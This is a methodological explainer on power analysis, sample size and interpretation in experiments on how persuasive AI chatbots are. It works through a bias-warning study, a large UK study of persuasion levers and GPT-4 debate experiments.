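The two z terms add up to the number of standard errors the true effect must be from zero. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimated difference between two groups. In the usual two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, an estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so z_α is 1.96. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all experiments would miss it, because chance makes estimates too low as often as too high. For 90 per cent of experiments to detect the effect, it must be another 1.28 standard errors from zero, so z_power is 1.28 and the total is 3.24. For 80 per cent power the total is 2.8, the figure Gelman (2023) uses in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*.

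The 2 is there because the researchers are comparing two averages, each with its own chance error. R² is the share of the variation in final answers that they can predict from what they knew about people beforehand, mainly their first answers. DiGiuseppe and Robison assumed an R² of 0.5, which gives 2 × 0.5 × 3.24² / 0.15², or about 467 people per arm. Without any information from before the conversation, R² would be 0 and they would need about 934. They estimated the power by simulating the experiment 10,000 times and chose 500 per arm, close to the formula's result. They ended up with 2,144 people, or about 536 per arm.

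Because the formula divides by the square of d, halving the expected effect quadruples the required sample. To detect a warning that cut persuasion by an eighth, the same design would need about 1,868 people per arm. Researchers who overestimate the effect will therefore recruit too few people. Those who take their expected effect from a small published study are likely to overestimate it, since significant estimates from small studies tend to be exaggerated.

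The minimum detectable effect is larger than the smallest estimate that would be significant, though people sometimes confuse the two. In this design, an estimate of about 0.09 standard deviations would be significant, because that is 1.96 standard errors. But if the true effect were 0.09, the experiment would fail to detect it half the time.

### Why the first answer saves so many participants

Someone who rates their support for a policy at 90 out of 100 before a conversation will probably still be well above average afterwards, whichever group they are in. If chance puts a few more such people in the treatment group, the treatment looks more persuasive than it is. Researchers can correct for this if they also measure support before the conversation. They compare each person's final answer with the answer expected from someone with the same starting point, so only the unpredictable part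 of the answers remains as noise. When first and final answers correlate at 0.71, the first answers explain about half the variance in the final ones (R² = 0.71² ≈ 0.5), which halves the required sample.

An R² of about 0.5 is realistic for many attitude scales. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss policies with a chatbot. Telling people that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them roughly halved its effect. They assumed an R² of 0.45 when planning the study. Their published results imply about 0.49, since the final answers had a standard deviation of 27.1 and the residuals from their statistical model had a standard deviation of 19.4.

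Many researchers used to avoid asking the same question twice because they worried that people would stick to their first answer to be consistent, or guess what the study was about. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared asking once with asking twice in six studies and found that the two designs tended to give the same results. But in a much larger test, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six classic experiments on each of three samples, with 13,163 people in all, and randomly varied whether people answered beforehand. The effect was smaller in 16 of the 18 comparisons when people had answered beforehand, although most of the individual differences were not significant.

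Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking first in most studies, because the gain in precision usually outweighs a small bias. But if asking first shrinks an effect by a tenth, the formula implies that researchers need 23 per cent more people to detect it at the same precision, so asking first reduces the required sample only if R² is above 0.19. It may also lengthen the survey and cause people to drop out, and *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the expected gains assume no loss of participants.

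### Counting the same gain twice

The power analysis for the bias-warning experiment counts the benefit of the first question twice. It divides by 1.43, the standard deviation of the changes (each person's final answer minus their first), and then applies an R² of 0.5. The changes already have the first answers subtracted. The formula should use the standard deviation of the final answers, because its 1 − R² term then removes the variation that the first answers predict.

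The size of the error depends on how much the answers vary. If first and final answers had the same spread and correlated at 0.71, the standard deviation of the changes would be 0.77 times that of the answers. A difference of 0.15 standard deviations of change would then equal about 0.115 standard deviations of the final answers. Detecting it would take about 800 people per arm, not 467.

The finished experiment provides a better check. DiGiuseppe and Robison reported their effects in both points and standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.53 for the final answers. They also describe the control group's change of 1.20 points as 83.6 per cent of a standard deviation, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.44 for the changes. These values are close enough that d = 0.15 was a fair description of a 0.23-point effect after all. The error was in the R², which came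 out at 0.156 instead of 0.5. With an R² of 0.156, the formula gives about 790 people per arm.

The R² was probably low because of how the researchers chose participants. Everyone had to agree at least moderately with a mistaken claim, so the first answers could take only three of the five values, while the final answers ranged over the whole scale. The first answers therefore varied too little to predict the final ones well. In the British experiment people could start anywhere from 0 to 100, and an R² near 0.5 was realistic. The American pilot also recorded answers before and after the conversation, so it could presumably have provided an estimate of R² as well as the standard deviation.

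The mistake did little damage, largely because the chatbot happened to be more persuasive than in the pilot. A 25 per cent cut was therefore 0.30 points, and the experiment was precise enough to have about a 94 per cent chance of detecting it. With the same precision, it would have had about a 75 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.23 points, compared with the planned 90. A team that used the same calculation for a weaker chatbot might end up with too little power.

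### How small an effect is worth detecting?

These calculations all depend on the decision to look for a 25 per cent reduction. DiGiuseppe and Robison called it a reasonable "smallest effect of interest" but added that they had "no scientific justification for this number." They chose it because a chatbot that lost a quarter of its persuasiveness would still be very persuasive.

*Sample Size Justification* (Lakens, 2022) lists six ways to justify a sample size, including studying almost everyone in the population, collecting as much data as the budget allows, running a power analysis and, last, acknowledging that there is no justification. This experiment combined a power analysis with the last approach, since the calculation was explicit but its most important input was a guess. Admitting this is much more useful than citing a convention would have been, because readers then know which number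 to question.

The researchers explained why chatbots would still matter after a 25 per cent cut, but not why a smaller cut would not matter. Whether a smaller cut matters depends on the decision someone has to make. A public health agency that used chatbots to correct false beliefs might care about losing 10 per cent of the benefit over millions of conversations. A regulator who wanted a warning to protect voters from manipulation might think even a 25 per cent cut too small to justify requiring one. The agency could start from the number of corrected beliefs it was willing to lose, say 5 in every 100 conversations, and work back to a sample size. The actual difference between the control and heavy groups was about 12 in every 100.

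A standardised effect does not settle the matter either, because the same d can represent quite different losses of persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also used d = 0.15, treating any smaller effect of an "AI-generated" label as negligible. In their study this was 3.7 points on a 100-point scale, or 29 per cent of the chatbot's effect in the control group. In the American experiment, 0.15 standard deviations of the final answers was 19 per cent of the control group's change.

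With a procedure to follow, researchers can do better than guess at the smallest effect of interest. In *Determining the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) gave 57 memory researchers materials for setting one, and most managed to choose a value. This doesn't show that they had good reasons for their choices, however, and nobody seems to have tried the exercise with persuasion researchers.

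The smallest effect of interest also matters when interpreting the result. The heavy warning cut persuasion by 28 per cent, but the lower end of the confidence interval is 16 per cent. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the warning reduces persuasion, though the reduction may be smaller than the 25 per cent threshold the researchers had set.

### Power calculated after the experiment

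Researchers sometimes recalculate power after an experiment, using the effect they observed. Journal reviewers and editors have often asked for this, especially when a result was not significant. In *The Abuse of Power*, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) found articles in 19 journals that recommended some form of power calculation after the experiment, and showed that the practice is pointless.

Observed power, which is calculated by treating the estimated effect as the true effect, depends entirely on the p-value. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50 per cent, and larger p-values give lower figures. The undirected warning changed the final answers by 0.026 points, with a standard error of 0.089, which gives an observed power of about 6 per cent. That figure only reflects the non-significant p-value, so it is not a reason to conclude that the study was too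 small and the warning might work after all. Likewise, the heavy warning's observed power of about 98 per cent only reflects its very small p-value.

Hoenig and Heisey also objected to calculating a detectable effect after the experiment and treating it as an upper limit on the true effect. In their example, the estimate is 2 and the confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so the data are compatible with a true value of 4. But the test would have had 97 per cent power to detect a true value of 4, so this method would suggest that 4 can be ruled out because the result was not significant.

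They advised looking at the interval, which for the undirected warning runs from about −0.15 to 0.20 points. The data are compatible with no effect and with a loss of up to a sixth of the chatbot's persuasiveness, but not with an effect as large as the heavy warning's estimated 0.34 points. A later section explains how to test directly whether an effect is negligible. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) accepts that observed power is usually uninformative for a single test, but objects to citing the 2001 article against every power calculation that uses observed effects.

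Researchers can still legitimately check a plan's assumptions against the finished data, as with the R² above, because the next team can use the corrected figure. DiGiuseppe and Robison drew a similar distinction when they told readers to treat their minimum detectable effect as a target for the design, not as a summary of the study's actual power.

### Comparing two warnings, or two kinds of people

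The experiment was designed to compare a warning with no warning, rather than the heavy warning with the light one. The estimates were 28 per cent for the heavy warning and 23 per cent for the light one, a difference of about 0.07 points, or 0.05 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from roughly −0.10 to 0.24 points. If the true difference were that size, a new experiment would need about 7,700 people in each arm to detect it with 90 per cent power. Comparing the heavy warning with the control group would take about 360 per arm, if the warning's true effect matched its estimate.

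This is because two versions of a treatment usually share most of their effect, so the difference between them is much smaller than the effect of either. In this case, even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because the heavy warning both added the material about Altman and removed some of the hedges. Republicans in the light group read that skewed training data "may cause" slanted answers, while those in the heavy group read that it "causes" them.

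A warning may also work better on some people than on others, which statisticians call an interaction. The heavy warning seemed to have a larger effect on Democrats than on Republicans, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.40). The researchers had to estimate this difference by calculating the warning's effect in each party and subtracting one from the other. Each effect uses only about half the sample, and the difference combines the chance errors of both. Gelman explains that with two groups of equal size, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect.

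An interaction as large as the average effect therefore needs four times the sample. Gelman thinks it more reasonable to expect an interaction half as large as the average effect. This needs sixteen times the sample, because halving the effect and doubling the standard error cuts the ratio between them to a quarter. If the heavy warning's average effect were 0.34 points, an interaction half that size would mean a loss of about 0.43 points among Democrats and 0.26 among Republicans. The table applies these multiples to the original plan, with 90 per cent power and an R² of 0.5.

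| What the researchers want to detect | People per arm |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 0.15 SD | 467 |
| An average effect of 0.075 SD | 1,868 |
| A difference between parties of 0.15 SD | 1,868 |
| A difference between parties of 0.075 SD | 7,472 |

*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* stresses that the multiple depends on the shape of the interaction, so it is not always sixteen. If a warning affected only one party, the interaction would be twice the average effect, and the same sample would be enough to test both. In an example between these extremes, from the research-methods blog Data Colada, a first study finds an effect with 100 people. A second study that tries to show that some condition reduces the effect by 70 per cent needs 800 people for the same power.

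Data Colada suspects that many published interactions came out significant because researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data, or that researchers found a significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in the other and concluded that the groups differed. DiGiuseppe and Robison avoided the second mistake by testing the difference itself. They also drew no strong conclusions from the variation between topics, although the heavy warning seemed to have a strong effect on four of the six topics and almost none on the other two.

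Their null results on interactions need the same caution. They found no significant evidence that the warnings worked differently for strong partisans, for people who distrusted the other party, or for people who trusted AI more. But the experiment was only just large enough for its main comparison. The confidence interval for the difference between the parties extends roughly 0.34 points in either direction, as large as the heavy warning's average effect. The warning could therefore be considerably more effective on Democrats than on Republicans, and an experiment of this size would probably not have shown it.

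## The 77,000-response experiment on what makes chatbots persuasive

The bias-warning experiment had enough people to measure only one effect well. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, was about 36 times as large. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported 76,977 responses from UK adults, most of whom had talked about politics with one of 19 language models. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They wanted to know whether a chatbot's persuasiveness depends mainly on its size, its training, its instructions or what it knows about the person. They ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 and preregistered each one.

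### One conversation, several comparisons

Participants first rated a political position, for example that the UK should reach net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The rating was the average of their answers to three questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then exchanged two to ten messages with a model and answered the same questions again. Most of the control group talked with a model about something harmless, such as dogs or working from home.

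For each person in the treatment group, a computer made several random choices. In the third experiment it chose:

- one of 697 political positions (the three experiments covered 707 in total)
- one of four models
- one of eight prompts, which told the model to rely on facts, for example, or on stories or moral values
- whether the model received information about the person
- whether a "reward model" selected the replies. This is a second model, which the team had trained on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. It picked the best of 20 candidates at each turn.

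Researchers call this a factorial design, and it uses every conversation in every comparison. About half of the third experiment's 17,834 persuasive conversations used the reward model, and comparing the two halves gives an effect with a standard error of 0.24 pp. About half of the same conversations used personal information, so they also give a second effect with about the same precision. If the team had run two separate experiments with half the people in each, both standard errors would have been about 0.34 pp. The design works because the computer made each choice independently, so people who got the reward model had, on average, the same mix of prompts and issues as people who did not.

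The drawback is that each result is an average over everything else that varied. The reward model added 0.80 pp on average across four models and eight prompts, but that average is a poor guide to its effect in any one combination. The third experiment had 128 combinations of model, prompt, reward model and personal information, most with about 165 people each. Judging from the published standard errors, final ratings in the treatment group varied by about 16 points around what the first ratings predicted. The estimate for a group of 165 therefore has a margin of error of about 2.5 pp.

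As in the previous experiment, interactions are less certain than averages. The team preregistered a test of whether the instruction to use facts helped newer models more than an older version of GPT-4o. The benefit was 3.15 pp larger for GPT-4.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.35 to 4.94) and 1.71 pp larger for a newer GPT-4o (−0.04 to 3.47, p = 0.056). The methods section describes both interactions as significant at p < 0.05, but the supplement's results show that only the GPT-4.5 interaction is.

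### What made the chatbots persuasive

Models told to use facts and evidence were the most persuasive, shifting opinion by an average of 10.6 pp across the experiments, compared with 8.3 pp for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. The difference of 2.29 pp is about ten times its standard error, so it would remain statistically significant after any correction for the number of prompts. Deep canvassing, the listening technique that Broockman and Kalla's canvassers used on doorsteps, did worst, 1.5 pp below the plain instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that chatbots may simply be bad at it.

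The reward model added 2.32 percentage points to two open models, which anyone can download and modify, but only 0.63 percentage points to models from companies such as OpenAI. Personal information added less than half a percentage point. Conversations were more persuasive than static messages. Among people who came back a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Greater persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. In the third experiment, 72 per cent of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 82 per cent under other prompts. The falsehoods may not have caused the persuasion. When the team told one model to invent evidence whenever this would help, it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts (−0.73 pp, interval −1.74 to 0.28).

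### The planned estimate and the unplanned split

The methods section states that it will identify which analyses were preregistered and which were exploratory. It labels the analysis of model size but not several others, including the average effects of the prompts and the reward model. Readers must check the three registrations to find out whether those were preregistered.

The team measured a model's size by compute, the number of calculations used to train it. They estimated how much each model changed opinions compared with the control group. This gave 22 estimates for 17 models, because some models appeared in more than one experiment. They then fitted a line through these estimates. The last column of the table gives the slope of the line, with 95 per cent Bayesian intervals, which readers can treat here much like confidence intervals.

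| Models in the analysis | Preregistered? | Estimates | Effect of ten times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Yes | 22 | +1.59 pp (1.07 to 2.13) |
| Open models that the team trained for conversation | No | 12 | +1.83 pp (1.42 to 2.25) |
| Models that their developers had trained for conversation | No | 10 | +0.32 pp (−1.18 to 1.85) |

The split makes sense because the team gave all the open models the same conversational training, so they differ mainly in size. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 also differ in their later training, which OpenAI and xAI keep secret. The split also matters for the article's claim that future gains in persuasiveness will come more from this later training than from size. Part of the evidence for that claim is that a newer version of GPT-4o beat an older one of roughly equal size by 3.5 pp.

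But the split was exploratory, and the team could have divided the models by company or by experiment instead. The difference between the two slopes is 1.39 pp, with an interval from 0.11 to 2.72 that barely excludes zero. The interval for the developers' models includes both zero and the 1.83 pp found for the open models, so the result doesn't establish that size has stopped mattering for commercial models. The estimate for the developers' models is based on seven models, and the sizes of some are guesses. GPT-4o's compute in the main table is about a quarter of the figure in one of the supplement's tables.

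The straight line is uncertain too. For the open models, a curve predicted the results somewhat better, but the team kept the line because the improvement was not significant. Persuasion rose by about 3.1 pp for each tenfold increase in compute from the smallest model to one with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and by about 1.4 pp from there to the largest. This comparison is also exploratory because its end points were chosen after seeing the results. The team's prediction that a model with 100 times the compute of the best models of the time would gain 3.2 pp assumes that the trend stays linear, but it may already be flattening.

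### Finding the best combination without rewarding luck

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive a chatbot would be if someone chose every setting to maximise persuasion. Simply reporting the highest average among all the combinations would exaggerate the effect, for the same reason that significant results from small studies do. Suppose 96 combinations, with 165 people each, all had a true effect of 10 pp. Chance would push some estimates up and others down, and the highest would be about 13 pp on average.

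To avoid this, the team used cross-fitting, which chooses the winners with one set of people and measures their effect with another:

1. Divide the conversations at random into several parts.
2. Set one part aside. Use the others to train a statistical model that predicts opinion change from the chatbot, prompt, training and use of personal information.
3. Predict the opinion change for the part set aside, then repeat until every conversation has a prediction from a model that never used it.
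4. Take the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and calculate how much opinion really changed in them.

If a combination looks good in one part of the data only because the people assigned to it there happened to be easily persuaded, its predictions in the other parts will be too high. But the people in those parts are no easier to persuade than average, so their results bring the estimate back down.

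The estimated effect was 15.9 percentage points (pp) for the top 500 conversations, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed with the position, the effects were 26.1 and 15.2 pp. About 30 per cent of the claims in the top conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. With 500 people, the margin of error on the 15.9 is roughly plus or minus 1.5 pp, and the figure probably reflects several strong combinations rather than the single best one. The third experiment supports the estimate. GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o had effects of 15.5 and 15.4 pp when told to use facts, so a strong model with the right prompt accounts for almost all of the 15.9.

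The article's best-known percentage has no such protection. The abstract says that training and similar methods increased persuasiveness by "as much as 51%". That figure is the largest of several results and comes from using a reward model with one small open model, whose persuasive effect rose from 5.9 to 9.0 percentage points. The average gain was about 32% for the open models and 6% for the companies' models.

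### What a large sample cannot buy

The article proposes that its results arose because chatbots persuade by supplying information. To test this, the team counted the checkable claims in each conversation and compared the eight prompts. Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more people, with a correlation of 0.77. But the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported a nearly identical interval, from 0.05 to 0.99, in the preprint they posted in July under the same title.

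The correlation is uncertain, despite more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, because it compares only eight prompts. With more participants, the study would have measured each prompt's effect more precisely, but the correlation would still have been calculated from eight points. For a correlation of 0.77 between eight points, the textbook formula gives an interval from 0.14 to 0.96, close to the published one. With fifty prompts, the interval would be 0.63 to 0.86, even if the number of participants stayed the same.

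The team also reported that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion, with a much narrower interval of 0.23 to 0.38. This is apparently because the analysis counts each prompt as a new data point in each of four sets of conversations, which gives 32 points from the same eight prompts.

Both of these analyses were preregistered, but a correlation across prompts still does not prove that claims persuade. The computer randomly assigned the prompts, so differences in persuasion between them are causal. But it did not randomise the number of claims, and the prompts also differed in tone, structure and how much the model listened. In the third experiment, models told to emphasise what other people think made about 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as models with the plain instruction, yet persuaded people slightly less. In an exploratory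 check, the correlation rose to 0.90 when the team replaced the count of claims with people's ratings of how much they had learned. This is weaker support than it looks, because changing their minds may itself lead people to say they learned a lot.

In the rest of the study, too, the number that matters depends on what the researchers are comparing or want to generalise about.

| Question | What the answer needs many of | How many there were |
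|---|---|---|
| Does a reward model make replies more persuasive? | Conversations | 17,834 in the third experiment |
| Do larger models persuade more? | Models | 17, including 7 with their developers' own training |
| Do prompts that produce more claims persuade more? | Prompts | 8 |
| Would the smallest models do as well on other issues? | Issues | 10 |
| Does the automatic fact-checker agree with human ones? | Messages that people also checked | 198, all from one model |

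The last row matters for the findings on accuracy. A version of GPT-4o rated all 466,769 claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers. But the fact-checkers saw only messages written by the older GPT-4o. If the automatic checker scored other models' claims more harshly or leniently, this test would not have revealed it.

### People who left early

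Between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of participants dropped out after random assignment, depending on the conversation. These rates are low, but they differed between groups. In the first experiment, 10.6 per cent of people who talked with the smallest model left without giving a final rating, compared with 3.1 per cent of the control group. Unequal dropout can bias a comparison. If the people who quit were those the chatbot had annoyed, it would look more persuasive than it was.

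To check, the team gave each participant who had dropped out a final rating equal to their first, as if the conversation had not changed their view. The slope for model size fell from 1.59 to 1.58 pp, and the smallest model's effect from 1.24 to 1.13. The doubtful interaction for the newer GPT-4o became weaker still, with a p-value of 0.122.

This check assumes that nobody who left had moved away from the chatbot's position. If they had all moved 10 points away from it, the smallest model's effect would nearly disappear, but where 3 per cent left, the effect would fall by only about 0.3 pp. Attrition therefore cannot explain the main results.

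### 76,977 responses from 42,357 people

The article originally described its 76,977 responses as "participants". On 4 February 2026 *Science* corrected this to 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, because many people had taken part in more than one experiment. The accepted manuscript gave the lower number in brackets in its methods section, but used the higher one in the abstract and discussion. The July preprint did not give the lower number. The lower number is a count of Prolific accounts, so anyone with two accounts is counted twice.

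Repeat participants can make standard errors too small, because the usual formulas assume that every response is independent, but two responses from the same person tend to be alike. If each person answers twice under the same treatment, and the chance errors in their two answers correlate at 0.5, the true standard error is about 22 per cent larger than the formula gives. But if the researchers randomise the treatment separately for each response, an unusually agreeable person is as likely to raise the average of one group as of the other. The errors then tend to cancel out, and the usual formula is about right.

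Hackenburg and colleagues made new treatment assignments in each experiment, so the correction hardly affects their comparisons between prompts, models and training methods. It matters more for the average effect of talking with a chatbot, because some people are easier to persuade than others, and an easily persuaded person who took part three times counts three times. 42,357 is the better measure of sample size for a claim about how persuadable British adults are.

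The methods section mentions no adjustment for repeat participants. Someone who took part in all three experiments could give four final ratings, because the first experiment included two conversations. Even if all four ratings had exactly the same error, adjusting for this would at most double the standard errors, and the advantage of the instruction to use facts would still be about five standard errors from zero.

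Another worry is that returning participants knew the study's purpose, because after each experiment they read that it measured whether AI could persuade them. Telling people this roughly halved the chatbot's effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but nothing similar seems to have happened here. The older GPT-4o shifted opinion by 8.4 pp in the first experiment, 8.5 in the second and 8.6 in the third. This is reassuring, though not a clean test, because the issues changed after the first conversation.

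### Paid volunteers and automated answers

Like DiGiuseppe and Robison, the team recruited everyone through Prolific. They repeated the analysis of model size with weights that matched the sample to the 2021 census on age, sex and education, and the results barely changed. Weights cannot correct for traits the census does not record, such as willingness to read long arguments on a screen. The team argued that comparisons between prompts or models should generalise better than absolute effect sizes. This is plausible because earlier research found that effects among paid online participants correlate strongly with those in nationally representative samples.

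An election regulator also needs to know the absolute size of the persuasive effect, and for that the setting may matter more than the sample. Participants had to exchange only two messages to be paid, yet conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The team acknowledged that it is unclear how many voters would argue with a political chatbot for that long in their own time.

A newer threat is that some respondents may have a chatbot complete the survey for them. To screen out careless people, Hackenburg and colleagues asked everyone what they would change about the world and why, and had a language model check that the answer was coherent. They also included a question with a hidden instruction to pick a particular answer. These checks catch people who type nonsense or do not read the questions, but a chatbot can easily pass both.

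Random assignment spreads automated respondents evenly across groups, so their presence alone would not create a difference between groups. But they would distort the estimate if they reacted to the arguments differently from people. Suppose a conversation moves people by 10 percentage points, and software produces one response in ten. The estimate falls to 9 points if the software's ratings never change, and rises to 12 if they shift by 30 because the software tends to agree with the chatbot. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

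Survey researchers have begun to take precautions against AI-generated answers. According to its methods note, the American survey company Verasight (2026) requires members to reply to a text message on a phone registered with a major US carrier, and uses Google's reCAPTCHA to detect automated responses. In the *Questionnaire* for a large American experiment on trust in climate scientists, participants must say whether they agree to answer without AI tools. A phone check makes it harder to run hundreds of fake accounts, but the owner of a real account can still paste in a chatbot's answers, and participants who promise not to use AI can break that promise. Neither the phone check nor the promise measures how common AI-generated answers are.

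### Who can afford a study like this

If each response cost £3 including fees (an illustrative figure), the 76,977 responses would cost about £230,000, before any spending on the models. The UK government and the Leverhulme Trust, a research charity, funded the team. The team also used Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer, and trained open models with up to 405 billion parameters. Few university departments could do the same, so an independent replication of the whole study is unlikely.

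The researchers published their analysis code and the aggregated data needed to reproduce the results. They did not publish the conversations, to protect participants' privacy. Outsiders can therefore recalculate the published figures, but without the transcripts they cannot count the claims made in the conversations again or check their accuracy.

Smaller teams can still replicate individual findings. Using the formula from the previous section and the same spread of 16 points, a study would need about 1,000 people per group to have 90 per cent power to detect the 2.29 pp advantage of the instruction to use facts. It would need about 29,000 per group to detect the 0.43 pp effect of personal information.

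## Small studies against large ones on personalisation and conversation

Hardly any earlier study was large enough to reliably detect a benefit from personalisation as small as 0.43 percentage points. Several had only 150 to 300 people in each group, yet some of these reported clear benefits. On conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with a chatbot persuaded people more than reading a message it had written, whereas a smaller American study found no difference. Sample size explains much of the disagreement about personalisation, but only part of the disagreement about conversation.

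### Tailored messages

Personalisation worries people because language models make it cheap. A campaign cannot afford to pay someone to write a different leaflet for every voter, but a language model can do it in seconds given a few facts about each person. Early studies gave conflicting results on whether tailored messages persuade better. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) reviewed three of them in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* and saw "a fragmented picture".

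Matz and colleagues (2024) found a benefit from personalisation. They had OpenAI's models write short texts for different personalities, such as one iPhone advertisement for extraverts and another for introverts, and asked people to rate them. Their seven experiments had between 120 and 471 people each. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were significant. They preregistered one experiment, in which 320 people each saw one version of an iPhone advertisement and one version of a speech on climate change. Participants rated the texts as more effective when the texts matched their personality or politics (p = 0.026 and p = 0.028), but they were not significantly more willing to pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

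Most of these experiments compared a matching message with a mismatched one. If introverts dislike an advertisement written for extraverts, that comparison will show a difference even when the introverts' own version is no better than a plain one. A campaign would want to know whether tailoring beats a good general message. Only the last experiment tested this, with 297 people and two products. Those who first saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more than those who first saw a general one (p = 0.037). The difference for Nike trainers was not significant.

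*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared both matched and mismatched charity appeals with general ones. In two preregistered experiments, with 658 and 642 people, each person saw six appeals and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some appeals were general, some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different reader. Mismatched appeals did worse than general ones in the first experiment, and matched appeals did better than general ones in the second. Comparing matched appeals only with mismatched ones could therefore overstate the benefit of tailoring, because the difference could include the penalty for a mismatch as well as the gain from a match.

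The other two early studies used political messages. Simchon and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT rewrite political advertisements to suit different personalities, and found the tailored versions slightly more persuasive than general ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) put people's demographic and political details into GPT-4's instructions. Its messages changed opinions, but the tailored ones did so no more than the others, as far as the experiment could tell. (Kobi Hackenburg went on to lead the large UK experiments.)

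Hackenburg and Margetts exchanged letters with Teeny and Matz in *PNAS* after publishing their article there. Caffier and colleagues cite Teeny and Matz for the view that language models are effective because they can fit a message to someone's demographic profile or personality. The two sides had partly measured different things. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how good an advertisement was, and people can like an advertisement without changing their minds.

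### The debates with GPT-4

The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from a live debate experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned each a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms, and a side to argue. Participants debated for ten minutes with either another participant or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The team divided the topics into three groups by how strongly people felt about them, which made 12 conditions with 50 debates in each. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

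Compared with people who debated another human, those who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal information had 81 per cent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent (95 per cent confidence interval 26 to 161 per cent). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 40 per cent of people agree more with their opponent after debating a human, the odds are 40 to 60. Raising those odds by 81 per cent increases the share of people from 40 to about 55 per cent, a relative increase of a little over a third.

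Much of the gap came from the human debates. In the 2024 working paper, which covered most of the same participants, people who debated another human moved 0.22 points away from their opponent on average, while people who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal information moved 0.14 points towards it. Salvi and colleagues suspected that participants partly persuade themselves when they argue for an assigned side. The experiment therefore measured how much people resisted an opponent while arguing the opposite side, which few chatbot users do.

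Salvi and colleagues preregistered the study in December 2023. The plan had nine conditions, and debates in which a human opponent received personal information were optional, depending on funding. The team ran these in full, disclosed the change and also reported the original analysis. The sample size was a weaker point. They did not calculate how many people they needed, and wrote only that their sample was similar to those in earlier publications, which is a poor guide if those samples were too small.

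Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal information tests the effect of personalisation. The original article reported this comparison in one clause, with a p-value of 0.04 and no confidence interval, and concluded that microtargeting with GPT-4 "strongly outperforms" GPT-4 without personal information. On 3 September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that the p-value came from a calculation error. The table includes the corrected result.

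| Comparison | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information against a human | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | < 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without it against a human | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| A human with personal information against a human without it | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 with personal information against GPT-4 without it | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% | 0.07 |

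The wrong p-value was already in the 2024 working paper. Peer reviewers did not catch it, and it then stayed in the journal for more than 15 months. The debates were in a public dataset all that time. Salvi and colleagues now write that they "cannot conclusively establish" from this comparison that personalisation gives GPT-4 an extra advantage.

The correction changed the paper's wording more than the strength of its evidence, which is nearly the same at a p-value of 0.04 as at 0.07. A benefit close to zero would have been plausible under either. This would have been obvious if the paper had reported the confidence interval from the start.

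Salvi and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to low power, but that explanation would fit every null result, a problem it shares with the observed power that Hoenig and Heisey criticised. The width of the confidence interval is more informative. It implies that the comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal information had 80 per cent power only to detect an increase in the odds of about 84 per cent or more, which is larger than the measured advantage of personalised GPT-4 over humans.

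### Significant here, not significant there

The first two rows of the table do not show that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive. Many readers would have made the common error of inferring that it did, even without the faulty p-value, because GPT-4 beat humans when it had personal information and did not significantly beat them when it lacked it.

Suppose two separate experiments test two chatbots, each with a standard error of 1.5 pp. The first chatbot shifts opinion by 4 pp, which is significant (p = 0.008), and the second by 2 pp, which is not (p = 0.18). The difference between the chatbots is 2 pp, but its standard error is about 2.1 pp because it combines the chance errors of both experiments. The p-value for the difference is therefore 0.35, and the second chatbot could easily be as persuasive as the first.

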